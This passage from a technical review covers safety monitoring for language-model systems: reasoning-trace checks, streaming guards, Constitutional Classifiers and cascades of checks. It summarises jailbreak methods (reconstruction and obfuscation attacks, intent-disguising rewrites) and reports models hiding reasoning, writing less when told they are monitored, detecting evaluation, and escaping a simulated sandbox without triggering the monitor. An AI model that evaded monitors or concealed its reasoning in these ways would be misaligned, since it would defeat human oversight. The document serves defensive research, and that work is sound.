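The first factor matters most for a checkpoint. Stopping at a harmful trace loses few good answers if harmful answers nearly always follow such traces, but if they seldom do, most of the stops are false refusals. Li and colleagues consider the connection strong and the exceptions rare. The formula cannot establish this because it holds for any model that reasons before it answers, so the operator has to measure the factor on the model in use.

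Kakkar and colleagues looked for the reverse mismatch, where a better-looking result hides worse reasoning. They found seven requests on which two models received different safety ratings. For two of those requests, the better-rated model had the higher proportion of harmful sentences (62.5 per cent against 41.7 per cent in one case). This is thin evidence, because the better rating still meant partly harmful and the ratings seem to be the ReasoningShield labels, which describe the trace rather than the final answer.

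Harmful text in a trace matters in itself if somebody reads it. Li and colleagues noted in 2025 that almost all providers of reasoning models showed traces to users. When users can see the trace, it is part of the output, and the output check should cover it. Harmful text also matters if the system saves the trace in memory or passes it to another agent, because the made-up burglary figure could be reused later without the doubts that surrounded it. In an agent, the trace may also be the last text the model writes before an irreversible tool call. If none of this applies, the system can usually let the model finish and pass the flag to the output check.

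### Intervening as the reasoning begins

A check can also act before the model has written much of its reasoning. *REACT* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) intervenes once, at the third token of the reasoning, and then lets the model continue normally. It changes the hidden state, the list of numbers that the model computes at each token, so it needs access to the model's internals.

The researchers started with 170 prompts, each with a safe and an unsafe continuation. They averaged the difference between the hidden states for the two, then adjusted the result so that it made safe continuations more likely and unsafe ones less likely. This gives a direction *δ*. A separate gate, trained on 450 harmful and 450 harmless requests, decides whether to use it. The new state is

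*h*′ = *h* + *g*(*h*) *αδ*,

where *h* is the original state, *α* sets the strength, and *g*(*h*) is 1 if the gate judges the request harmful and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the gate's threshold so that it would fire on at most 5 per cent of harmless requests in a development set.

The main test used a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters. An output counted as safe only if both the trace and the answer were safe.

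| Version | Safe on 273 StrongREJECT requests | Safe on 450 requests derived from SORRY-Bench | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 29.06% | 47.48% | 5.33% |
| Change applied to every request | 82.05% | 75.11% | 10.67% |
| Change applied only when the gate fires | 82.05% | 74.96% | 5.40% |

The model refused few harmless requests because of the gate, and refused twice as many without it. But the 500 harmless requests were short general instructions, so they are weak evidence of how the gate would treat a resident's question about crime and the newcomers.

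Llama Guard 3 rated safety, but it scored no higher than 44 on traces in Li and colleagues' comparison, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. A human annotator who read 100 pairs of responses from each harmful set also found a large improvement, with the share of safe responses rising from 33 to 87 per cent on the first set and from 41 to 63 per cent on the second.

Almost all of REACT's effect comes from changing one token. In 94 per cent of the StrongREJECT pairs that Zhang and colleagues could evaluate, its change to the hidden state turned the next token from "I" into "the". Substituting that token alone produced about 98 per cent of the gain. REACT is therefore better understood as an intervention at the start than as continuing supervision, and it does nothing to catch a trace that goes wrong later. The benefit also varies by model. On Qwen3-8B, which already gave safe outputs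 about 80 per cent of the time, the effect ranged from a gain of 6 points to a loss of 5, depending on the position tested.

The same experiments indicate that monitors have limited accuracy this early. Zhang and colleagues trained probes to predict which StrongREJECT requests would lead to an unsafe output. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probes scored 0.65 with the prompt alone, 0.71 at the third token and 0.75 at the fifth.

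### How far to rely on the trace

All of this assumes that the trace reflects what the model is doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, gives two reasons why it might. The first is necessity. A transformer, the design behind most language models, passes information through a fixed number of layers for each token, so when a task takes more dependent steps than those layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The second is propensity, meaning that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

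A model's need to reason in text gives the stronger assurance, but only on difficult tasks. Korbak and colleagues point out that some harmful actions need little reasoning, and that even on hard tasks the text may show only the innocent part of the reasoning. This protection often does not cover hate speech and misinformation, because a model can produce a slur or invent a burglary figure in one sentence without preparation. If the model has no information that the figure is false, its trace will not show any intention to deceive either.

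Reasoning traces are still useful. Korbak and colleagues cite agents that stated in their reasoning that they were following instructions planted on a website. A check on the retrieved page might have missed those instructions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors reading the chain of thought did far better than monitors given only actions and final outputs, and that longer reasoning was easier to monitor.

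Evidence from 2026 points to a decline in how well models can be monitored through their reasoning. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what their reasoning showed. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had identified sources of this control and of the ability to reason without writing. Models that predict text better (those with lower perplexity) reason better without a written trace, and some changes of architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control over the trace. The study treats both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale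 them up.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

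According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when testers told them to, though they still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they measure how well models can do this, not how often they do it in normal use.

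Two other observations in the report matter when measuring how well a trace check works. OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told that they were being monitored. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of the runs in one pre-release test. If a model behaves differently under test, the miss rate on a test set may understate the miss rate on live traffic.

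Developers can also make reasoning traces less reliable as evidence by how they train the model. Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding a model for inoffensive-looking reasoning may make the text less faithful to how the model reaches its decisions. Rewards based on the final answer can also indirectly affect the trace. An operator who fine-tunes a model should therefore hesitate to use the trace check's results as a training signal, since the model may learn to write traces that pass the check without changing its answers.

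Other kinds of training may make traces easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output. It measures this with mutual information, which is roughly how much reading the trace reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output. Because the method needs no monitor, it does not teach the model to satisfy one. Monitorability improved in all three models whose traces the researchers had deliberately made less informative. In models with unaltered traces, monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses.

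### What the system has to expose

Tool calls, tool results and retrieved documents can be checked because they must pass through software outside the model. A tool call has no effect until software receives it, and the model cannot use a page that software has not supplied. The model therefore cannot prevent these checks from running, provided that every route to the outside passes through a checkpoint. One approved call to a tool that runs code can set off many actions, so the operator has to limit what the code can access as well as inspect the call.

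A monitor can see an action without recognising it as harmful. In another AISI test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can access, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. This version had no safeguards, and it declined to try in 64 per cent of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. For ordinary tool calls, fixed limits on recipients, data and permissions are valuable because they do not depend on a monitor understanding what the agent is doing.

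A plan belongs with the tool calls if software enforces it, and with the chain of thought if the model can ignore it. Checks on the chain of thought work only if the model writes down the relevant reasoning in a readable form. Probes of hidden states don't need written reasoning, but they require access to the model's internals, and the early probes in REACT predicted unsafe outputs only moderately well.

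An operator should therefore give more weight to a suspicious trace than to a clean one. If a trace check flags 40 per cent of harmful cases and 5 per cent of harmless ones, a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 0.40/0.05, or 8. A clean trace multiplies them by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, so it is only weak evidence that a case is harmless. If the trace for the council's newsletter contains doubts about the burglary figure, the system should hold the email. If the trace looks fine, the email should still go through the checks on its recipients and text.

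## Checking the answer, alone or together with the prompt

An output check can run while the model writes an answer or after the answer is complete, and it can send a failed answer back for rewriting. These choices affect how long the user waits and what they may see before the check finishes. The operator also has to decide whether to give the check only the answer or the whole conversation.

### Finished answers and streamed answers

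Chatbots usually stream an answer, showing it word by word as the model writes. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a check needs the complete answer, the system must either hold everything back until the check finishes or display text that the check may later reject. In the second case, the user may copy the text before the system withdraws it.

A streaming check judges the answer repeatedly as the model writes it. It can run after every token, but a few words often reveal little about what the full sentence will say. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs the check after each sentence instead. A buffer hides each new sentence until a guard model has read and passed it. Meanwhile, the main model writes the next sentence.

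Yu and colleagues estimated the delay by replaying answers at simulated speeds. The average answer had 160 tokens in 16 short chunks, and each call to the guard took 36 milliseconds. For a model that writes 40 tokens a second, their figures give these times:

| Arrangement | First text appears after | Whole answer appears after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Check the finished answer, then show it | 4.04 s | 4.04 s |
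| Stop writing while the guard checks each chunk | 0.29 s | 4.58 s |
| Check each chunk while the model writes the next | 0.29 s | 4.04 s |

The buffer hides nearly all the checking time as long as the guard is faster than the model. At 320 tokens a second, the guard is no longer faster, and the total extra delay rises from 36 to about 100 milliseconds. Network delays and queues would add to all these times.

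Streaming costs some accuracy because the check has less to go on. Kavumba and colleagues compare two versions of Qwen3Guard with 8 billion parameters. The version for finished answers has an average F1 of 83.6 on six sets of answers, and the streaming version 80.4. Their own guard, StreamGuard, reaches 81.9 by forecasting where an answer is heading. To create the training data, four language models each write four continuations of a partial answer, and an existing guard scores the 16 completed answers from 0 to 1. StreamGuard learns to predict the average:

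target = (1/16) Σ score(partial answer + continuation *m*).

An answer that begins "To build a bomb, first you must" therefore gets a high score before it contains any instructions.

StreamGuard flagged 92.6 per cent of 813 unsafe answers by the end of the sentence in which the unsafe content began. It flagged another 2.5 per cent later and missed 4.9 per cent. If a buffer holds each sentence until the guard has checked it, a flag by the end of that sentence prevents the user from seeing any of it. But in 91 per cent of the 813 answers the unsafe content began in the first sentence, so the test is weak evidence about answers that become unsafe later.

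Other streaming guards detect most harmful answers early. The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) performed at least 95 per cent as well as full-answer detectors after reading, on average, the first 18 per cent of the tokens. SentGuard caught 90.5 per cent of unsafe answers within two sentences, averaged over five benchmarks, and wrongly flagged 7.4 per cent of safe answers at some point.

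Guards designed for finished answers can produce far more false alarms when they run after every sentence. On Yu and colleagues' benchmark, which includes reasoning as well as answers, Qwen3Guard's full-answer version flagged 45 per cent of safe responses at some point, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 59 per cent. SentGuard had an advantage because it was trained on data from the same source. An operator who wants to stream answers should still choose a guard trained on partial answers, and measure false refusals per answer rather than per verdict.

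It makes more sense to check for abuse during streaming, and to hold back an answer with important factual claims until it is complete. Suppose one sentence in the council's report describes an anonymous post blaming the newcomers for 40 per cent of burglaries, and the next adds that police records contradict this. A check that stops the answer after the first sentence cuts off the correction. Looking up a figure can also take longer than writing the next sentence, and then the buffer no longer hides the delay.

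### Rewriting an answer that fails

When an answer fails, the system can discard it and ask the model to try again. *RAIL Guard* (2026) also supplies the reasons for the failure. A safety-tuned model, or the model that wrote the original, revises the text using the answer's scores on each dimension of the policy. *Carolina Guide* (2026) describes an assistant for questions about university policy. Its check corrects minor violations in a draft and rejects drafts with major ones.

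Some failed answers need revision or checking rather than blocking. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Guarding with Judgment*, trained a guard for conversations with text and images that gives one of four verdicts. "Allow" releases the answer, "warn" calls for a revision that keeps the permissible part, "review" calls for clarification or verification, and "refuse" blocks the answer. An unnecessary slur in the council's report would call for "warn", because the model can remove it without losing anything. An unsupported burglary figure would call for "review", because somebody has to find the police records first. The distinctions are not always obvious. The people who labelled the researchers' examples initially agreed on the verdict 86 per cent of the time.

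Regeneration makes the user wait for a second draft and a second check. The system also has to keep the first draft hidden from the user. As with tool calls, retries need a limit. If every draft is harmful and the check independently misses one in ten, the chance that one gets through within three attempts is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent.

A rewrite may also fix only the problem the check found. If a draft contains insults and a false burglary figure, and it fails because of the insults, the model may return a polite version that still contains the false figure. The new draft therefore has to go through every output check again, including those the old draft passed.

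### What a check can miss without the conversation

Suppose a resident asks whether the newcomers are all thieves and demands a one-word answer, and the assistant replies "Yes". An output check would pass this reply because the word is harmless on its own. Another resident pastes in a threatening letter and asks for a translation to show the police. The assistant should provide the translation, but an output check might block it because it is full of slurs. An exchange check could get both cases right because it also examines the request.

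The disadvantage of an exchange check is that an attacker can influence it through the part of the conversation they write, for example by claiming that the abuse is for training moderators. The AI company Anthropic first tried a separate check on the answer and then an exchange check.

### Constitutional Classifiers: two separate checks

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built one classifier to check prompts and another to check outputs, both from a written policy they call a constitution. It lists harmful topics, such as buying restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as the properties of household chemicals. The harmless list helps the classifiers learn the boundary between the two.

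A language model without safety training turns the policy into training data by writing requests on all these topics, then harmful and harmless answers. Another model filters out accidental refusals. The researchers then create variants by translating and paraphrasing the examples and inserting them into known jailbreaks. They also add model-written attacks and a large pool of ordinary harmless text. If the policy changes, they can edit the constitution and generate new data.

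The input classifier reads only the prompt, while the output classifier reads only the answer. At each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the stream if the estimate exceeds a threshold. To test whether it stops early enough, the researchers cut off blocked answers at the token that triggered the stop. In a set of about 10,000 jailbreak attempts, 117 of the truncated answers already contained harmful information.

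An output classifier that never sees the prompt cannot understand an answer written in a code that the prompt defines. The researchers therefore trained the input classifier to block prompts that try to set up such a code. This makes the two checks depend on each other. If a coded request gets past the input classifier, the output classifier is also likely to fail.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets answers to nearly all such questions. After an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, none of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. One report seemed to succeed, but only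 because a software error released up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had raised an alarm. Operators therefore have to test both the classifier and the code that acts on its verdicts.

The prototype refused about 44 per cent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot, which made it unusable as a product. A later version, with a policy on chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and required 23.7 per cent more computing. In automated tests, it reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86 per cent to less than 5 per cent. But participants in the bounty programme had attacked the prototype, so the results against human attackers and the low refusal rate come from different systems.

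### Constitutional Classifiers++: one exchange check

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two further kinds of attack that exposed weaknesses in checking the prompt and the answer separately. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful question through something harmless, such as a long computer program, and asks the model to reassemble and answer it. In an obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer, for instance by referring to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings. The answer may look innocent to anyone who has not read the prompt.

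These disguises can make the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2 per cent, but two attacks that combined fragments with disguised output reduced its score to 32.3 and 49 per cent. The difference between these two reduced scores worried the researchers because it suggests attackers could find a disguise that reduces the model's performance less.

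The researchers replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first, then checks the prompt and answer together as the answer is generated. The existing input classifier worked well in this role without special training. The first version used 50 per cent more compute than the separate checks, so the researchers added a classifier that uses less compute in front of it to form a cascade.

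In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe that reads the main model's internal activations at every layer and combines them into a score for each token. During training, the researchers average this score over 16 tokens so that a single odd word does not trigger an alarm. They also give most weight to the points where the probe is most confident of harm, because otherwise it would learn to flag the harmless opening of a harmful exchange.

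The probe costs almost nothing to run because the main model has already computed the activations. It sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to an exchange classifier, and the system based its final decision on a weighted combination of both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Customers of a commercial model usually lack the access to its internals that a probe needs.

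The table compares the four systems. Anthropic counted an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Relative cost of checking | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | High-risk attacks per million attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
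| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by an exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the first exchange classifier. In a month-long trial on live traffic, it would have refused one request in 2,000. Some of those requests were presumably harmful, so the false refusal rate may be lower.

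It is less clear that reading the prompt makes the check more robust. At the first system's rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four high-risk attacks, with roughly a one in five chance of two or fewer. The three exchange systems together had eight in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 at the first system's rate. That difference is unlikely to be luck, but part of it may have nothing to do with the prompt. The exchange classifier was a larger model than the output classifier it replaced, the later systems used newer classifiers, and Anthropic changed half the questions and the rewards.

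Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two exchange classifiers, with considerable effort and automated tools.

These robustness results all concern dangerous technical knowledge, not hate speech or misinformation. Someone trying to make a weapon needs detailed and correct answers to many questions, so a safeguard that lets through only fragments is still useful. A single hateful paragraph can do harm by itself, and a model can write one without being good at science. Checking the prompt together with the answer also doesn't help verify the burglary figure if the police records appear in neither. The refusal rates may also be different for hate speech and misinformation, because ordinary users discuss minorities and politics far more often than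 nerve agents.

### Keeping the output check blind to the prompt

The main reason to hide the prompt from the output check is to make it harder for the same text to mislead both that check and the prompt check. A false claim of good intentions that misleads the prompt check can also mislead an exchange check, but a blind output check does not receive it. To influence the blind check, an attacker has to get the main model to write something misleading, and the model may refuse or do it badly.

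Extra context can change a guard's verdict even when nobody is trying to mislead it. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guard models on the same harmful questions and answers twice, once with the question alone and once with harmless Wikipedia passages added to it. The test used more than 54,000 answers from eight language models. The passages changed the verdict on 8.4 per cent of answers on average, and on between 5 and 15 per cent for individual guards.

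She and her colleagues examined 150 of these changes and found that 64 per cent replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one. If that sample is typical, the passages turned about 5.4 per cent of verdicts from right to wrong and corrected about 3 per cent. A single passage produced most of the effect, so even a short context may not be safe. The guards received the user's question in both conditions, so the experiment shows the risk of adding documents but does not compare checking the answer alone with checking it together with the prompt.

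A check that sees only the answer can still fail because of the prompt, as the obfuscation attacks on Anthropic's first system showed. The prompt couldn't directly influence the output classifier because it was hidden from it, but the classifier also lacked the information it needed to decode the answer.

An operator can run both kinds of output check. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an exchange classifier could work alongside an output-only classifier as defence in depth, although they tested the exchange classifier without one. For the council, an output-only check could look for slurs and threats while an exchange check looks at what the resident asked for. The two would give different results for the translated letter, and the operator would need a rule for such cases.

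### Judging intent and harm together

Thota, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Intent and Harm*, try to benefit from context without letting the judgements of intent and harm immediately influence each other. Their system waits for the complete answer, then gives the prompt and the answer to two instances of a language model. A Task Analyst assesses what the user is trying to do, including whether they want new material or a translation or summary of existing text. A Safety Analyst assesses whether the answer could do harm.

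Neither analyst sees the other's first assessment. In a second round, they read each other's reasoning and can revise their assessments. A third instance, the Judge, then decides whether to release the answer. The Judge should give serious, usable harm in the answer more weight than an innocent purpose, but should allow an answer that only sounds alarming if the purpose is clearly legitimate.

The researchers also tested versions that received only one side of the exchange. The table gives F1 scores, with Gemini 3 Flash in every role.

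| Type of threat | Prompt only | Answer only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jailbreaks | 91.2 | 88.7 | 96.1 |
| Prompt injection | 84.6 | 81.1 | 93.4 |
| Phishing and social engineering | 95.6 | 94.4 | 98.1 |
| Malicious code and cyber abuse | 82.1 | 88.9 | 92.7 |
| Harmful or dangerous content | 90.1 | 92.6 | 95.8 |

Reading the prompt and answer together helped in every category. This is cleaner evidence for this approach than Anthropic's comparison, because the model and the procedure stayed the same. The last category combines hate speech with harassment, sexual content and dangerous instructions. Misinformation has no category of its own.

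The procedure also reduced false refusals. The full system wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent of harmless requests that sound risky, compared with 17.2 per cent for the Safety Analyst alone and 22.1 per cent for blocking whenever either analyst objected. It caught 91.8 per cent of unsafe cases, slightly fewer than the 94.1 per cent caught by blocking whenever either analyst objected.

Thota and colleagues then simulated an attacker who knows how the system works. Another model rewrote 8,413 harmful requests to make them look like education, research or security training. The share of harmful answers that got through rose from 4.1 to 7.3 per cent for the full system, and from 12.8 to 21.9 per cent for a single model that reasoned through the whole decision. Further claims of good intentions, aimed at the Judge, raised the full system's figure to 8.9 per cent.

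The results for the separate analysts give some support to a blind output check. Under the rewritten attacks, the Task Analyst alone missed 28.6 per cent of harmful cases and the Safety Analyst alone missed 16.4 per cent. A deceptive purpose seems to do less damage when the check focuses on the answer. But the Safety Analyst could still read the prompt, and the researchers did not report how the answer-only version handled these attacks.

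All three roles use the same underlying model and so share its blind spots. The system also keeps no memory between sessions, so it can miss a harmful project that someone spreads over several days. Each decision takes 2.81 seconds and 1,740 tokens, about twice what one model needs to reason about the case. Thota and colleagues therefore recommend it as a second stage for uncertain or high-risk exchanges. The council could use it for a report on the newcomers and leave questions about bin collections to a faster check that uses fewer tokens.

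## Combining the checks: decision rules, order and cost

An operator with several checks needs a rule for combining their results. Depending on that rule, the same three checks can let through either 8 or nearly 500 of every 1,000 harmful requests.

### Veto, majority vote and weighted score

A veto rule blocks content if any check flags it, while a majority rule blocks it only if more than half of the checks do. A weighted score rule multiplies each check's score by a weight, adds the results, and blocks the content if the total crosses a threshold.

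Voting works best among checks that receive the same text. The system in *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) labels harmful German tweets by a simple majority vote of nine classifiers, all of which receive the full tweet. The classifiers form three groups, and those within a group share a language model and a training method and differ only in which part of the data they were trained on. The designers combined the groups because they expected different models to make different errors.

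Checks at different points in a pipeline examine different texts, so a majority vote can discard the only relevant evidence. In the council example, the prompt check passes a polite question and the output check passes a politely worded draft. Only the check on retrieved pages receives the abusive post, and a majority vote would overrule its flag by two to one. Each check therefore needs a veto over the material only it examines. The veto can be narrow, so that flagging a page removes that page without stopping the rest of the task.

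A majority vote is also easier to attack than a veto. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a vote withstands changes to the input if more than half of the models keep giving the same verdict. An attacker therefore has to fool only two of three checks to get past a majority vote, but all three to get past a veto.

Some rules fall between the two. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 language models judged whether other models' outputs were valid, and they tended to approve invalid ones. With a threshold of eight votes, the highest error on any of six sets of outputs was 14.8 per cent. Rejecting an output as soon as four judges objected cut that to 2.8 per cent, after the researchers repaired missing data. A low threshold for objections suits lenient checks like these, but it would make results worse with checks that already reject too often.

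Weighted scores have a different weakness, in that a good score on one criterion can make up for a bad one on another. Cloudera's *LLM judge in Guardrails*, the documentation of a commercial product, describes a judge that scores answers for harmlessness (weight 50), following instructions (30) and relevance (20). By default, the system blocks anything that scores below a threshold of 70 to 75. If the judge rates each criterion from 0 to 100 and takes the weighted average, an answer with 50 for harmlessness and full marks for the rest scores 25 + 30 + 20 = 75 and passes. An operator can prevent this by also setting a minimum score for harmlessness.

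### An illustrative million requests

Suppose a service receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and has three checks that read the same text. Each check misses 20 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. These figures are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Rule | Harmful requests that pass | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are harmful |
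|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One check alone | 200 | 19,980 | 3.8% |
| Veto: any one objects | 8 | about 58,700 | 1.7% |
| Majority: two of three object | 104 | about 1,180 | 43% |
| Unanimity: all three object | 488 | 8 | 98% |

Under the veto, a harmful request passes only if all three checks miss it, which happens with probability 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. A harmless request passes only if all three clear it, so the veto blocks 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9 per cent, of harmless requests. A harmful request gets past the majority rule if at least two checks miss it:

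3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4 per cent.

The same calculation with 0.02 in place of 0.2, and 0.98 in place of 0.8, gives 0.12 per cent of harmless requests blocked.

Moving from the majority rule to the veto stops 96 more harmful requests and blocks about 57,600 more harmless ones, or 600 for each additional harmful request stopped. If one request in ten were harmful, the same checks would block only five or six more harmless requests for each additional harmful one stopped. The rarer harmful requests are, the more harmless ones the veto blocks for each additional harmful one it stops. That may still be justified if a single miss could help someone build a weapon, but hardly for mild insults.

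The comparison also depends on the thresholds. For the veto to block no more harmless requests than the majority rule, each check could wrongly flag only about one in 2,500 of them, instead of one in 50. Thresholds that strict would push the miss rates above 20 per cent. An operator should therefore compare rules at thresholds that give the same number of false refusals.

### When two checks miss the same cases

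Independence made the veto's miss rate so low. For two checks on the same input, with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the general formula is

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *r* is the correlation between their misses. To calculate *r*, count each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. The square root is the product of the two standard deviations, so the second term is the covariance, the amount by which overlap raises the joint miss rate.

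If two checks each miss 10 per cent of cases, both miss the same case 1 per cent of the time when their misses are uncorrelated (*r* = 0) and 4.6 per cent of the time when *r* = 0.4. At *r* = 0.4, the second check misses 46 per cent of the cases that got past the first, compared with 10 per cent of all cases. When the two miss rates are equal, a correlation of 0.4 removes exactly 40 per cent of the benefit of adding the second check.

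A low correlation can be misleading when the miss rates differ. If one check misses 1 per cent and the other 10 per cent, their correlation cannot exceed about 0.30. At that value, the weaker check misses everything that the better one misses and so catches nothing extra.

The formula also works for false flags, where overlapping errors help users because the checks block fewer harmless requests. If two checks each wrongly flag 2 per cent of harmless requests and either can veto a request, together they block 3.96 per cent of them when their errors are independent and about 3.2 per cent when the correlation is 0.4.

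*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* argues that models trained on overlapping data acquire common biases and so cannot be fully independent. The estimate of 8 misses for the veto in the million-request example is therefore optimistic. With three or more checks, the correlations between pairs do not determine the joint miss rate, so the operator has to count the test cases that every check missed.

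### Cascades

In a simple cascade, a screen that uses little compute checks every request and passes suspicious ones to a judge that uses more compute and decides whether to block them. The system blocks a request only if both flag it, so the judge reduces false refusals but can't catch anything the screen has cleared.

Suppose a screen catches 98 per cent of harmful requests and sends them to a judge, which catches 95 per cent of those. Of 1,000 harmful requests, the screen clears 20 and the judge clears 49 of the remaining 980. The cascade misses 69, or about 7 per cent. The two counts can be added because each request leaves the cascade at only one stage. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) uses the same property to divide a question-answering system's errors among its stages. Here the judge accounts for most of the misses, but even a perfect judge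 would not catch the 20 requests the screen cleared.

The average cost of checking a request is

cost of screen + share escalated × cost of judge.

If the judge costs 50 times as much as the screen and checks 5 per cent of traffic, the total is 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.5 times the screen's cost, compared with 50 times for running the judge on everything. The formula also fits Anthropic's cascade of two exchange classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues report that the screen accounts for 77 per cent of the cascade's cost because it passes only a tenth of traffic to a judge three times as expensive.

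More false alarms are acceptable from a screen than from a check that blocks requests by itself, because a judge reviews what the screen flags. In a million requests, the 5 per cent sent to the judge would include about 49,000 harmless ones. If the judge wrongly flagged 2 per cent of those, the system would refuse only 980 harmless requests. The true number would probably be higher, because the judge is more likely to flag a harmless request that the screen has already flagged.

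The delivery company DoorDash uses cascades to check messages between customers and couriers. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025) describes a first version with three layers. A free moderation service with a very low threshold cleared about 90 per cent of messages, a fast language model checked the rest, and about 0.2 per cent went on to a slower, more precise model. After collecting about 10 million data points, DoorDash trained its own model to replace the first two layers. That model settles 99.8 per cent of messages alone, usually in under 300 milliseconds. Messages it flags can take up to three seconds. QCon AI's *After It Works* describes a newer DoorDash platform with a similar design, in which about 90 per cent of content never reaches the expensive layers.

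A cascade can also let the first check, which takes little compute, block the clearest cases. The system then needs two thresholds, so that it allows anything below the lower one, blocks anything above the upper one, and sends the cases in between to the judge. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested this arrangement on requests for help with cyberattacks. The first check was a probe of the main model's internal activations, and the judge was a language model, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. They measured a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a miss.

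Sending about 8 per cent of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or Flash alone. The gain in accuracy is uncertain because the error bars were wide, but the saving is clear. One cascade did better than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. Beyond a certain point, sending more cases to the judge raised the error, so using the more expensive model more often is not always safer.

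A cascade is most vulnerable when a screen is confident and wrong. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a cascade made of fixed text patterns, a small classifier that runs on an ordinary processor, and a neural network that runs on a graphics processor. On prompts from familiar sources, the small classifier settled 80 per cent at close to its best accuracy. On attacks from sources left out of its training, it confidently labelled 72 per cent harmless, so they never reached the neural network. The classifier relies on words and phrases from its training data and gives almost no weight to new vocabulary. Sending 20 per cent of the unfamiliar prompts to the neural network raised F1 only from 43.5 to 57.3.

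Random spot checks of cleared traffic are a poor way to find such failures when harm is rare. In the illustrative cascade, the screen clears 950,000 requests, including 20 harmful ones. A random 1 per cent sample would contain 9,500 requests, of which 0.2 on average would be harmful. The operator will learn more by regularly sending known harmful requests through the screen, including new kinds of attack.

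### Severity levels and a running estimate of risk

A system that records how serious each problem is can repair minor problems and block only the worst. Huang and colleagues built a research assistant that checks the prompt, plan, sources and report, and uses three levels of severity. At level 3 the assistant stops. At level 1 or 2 a model redacts or repairs the text and the work continues. This approach suits checks at different points because each check can repair the material it examines. When a mistaken flag leads to a repair, the user gets an altered answer instead of a refusal, so the operator has to count unnecessary edits as well as false refusals.

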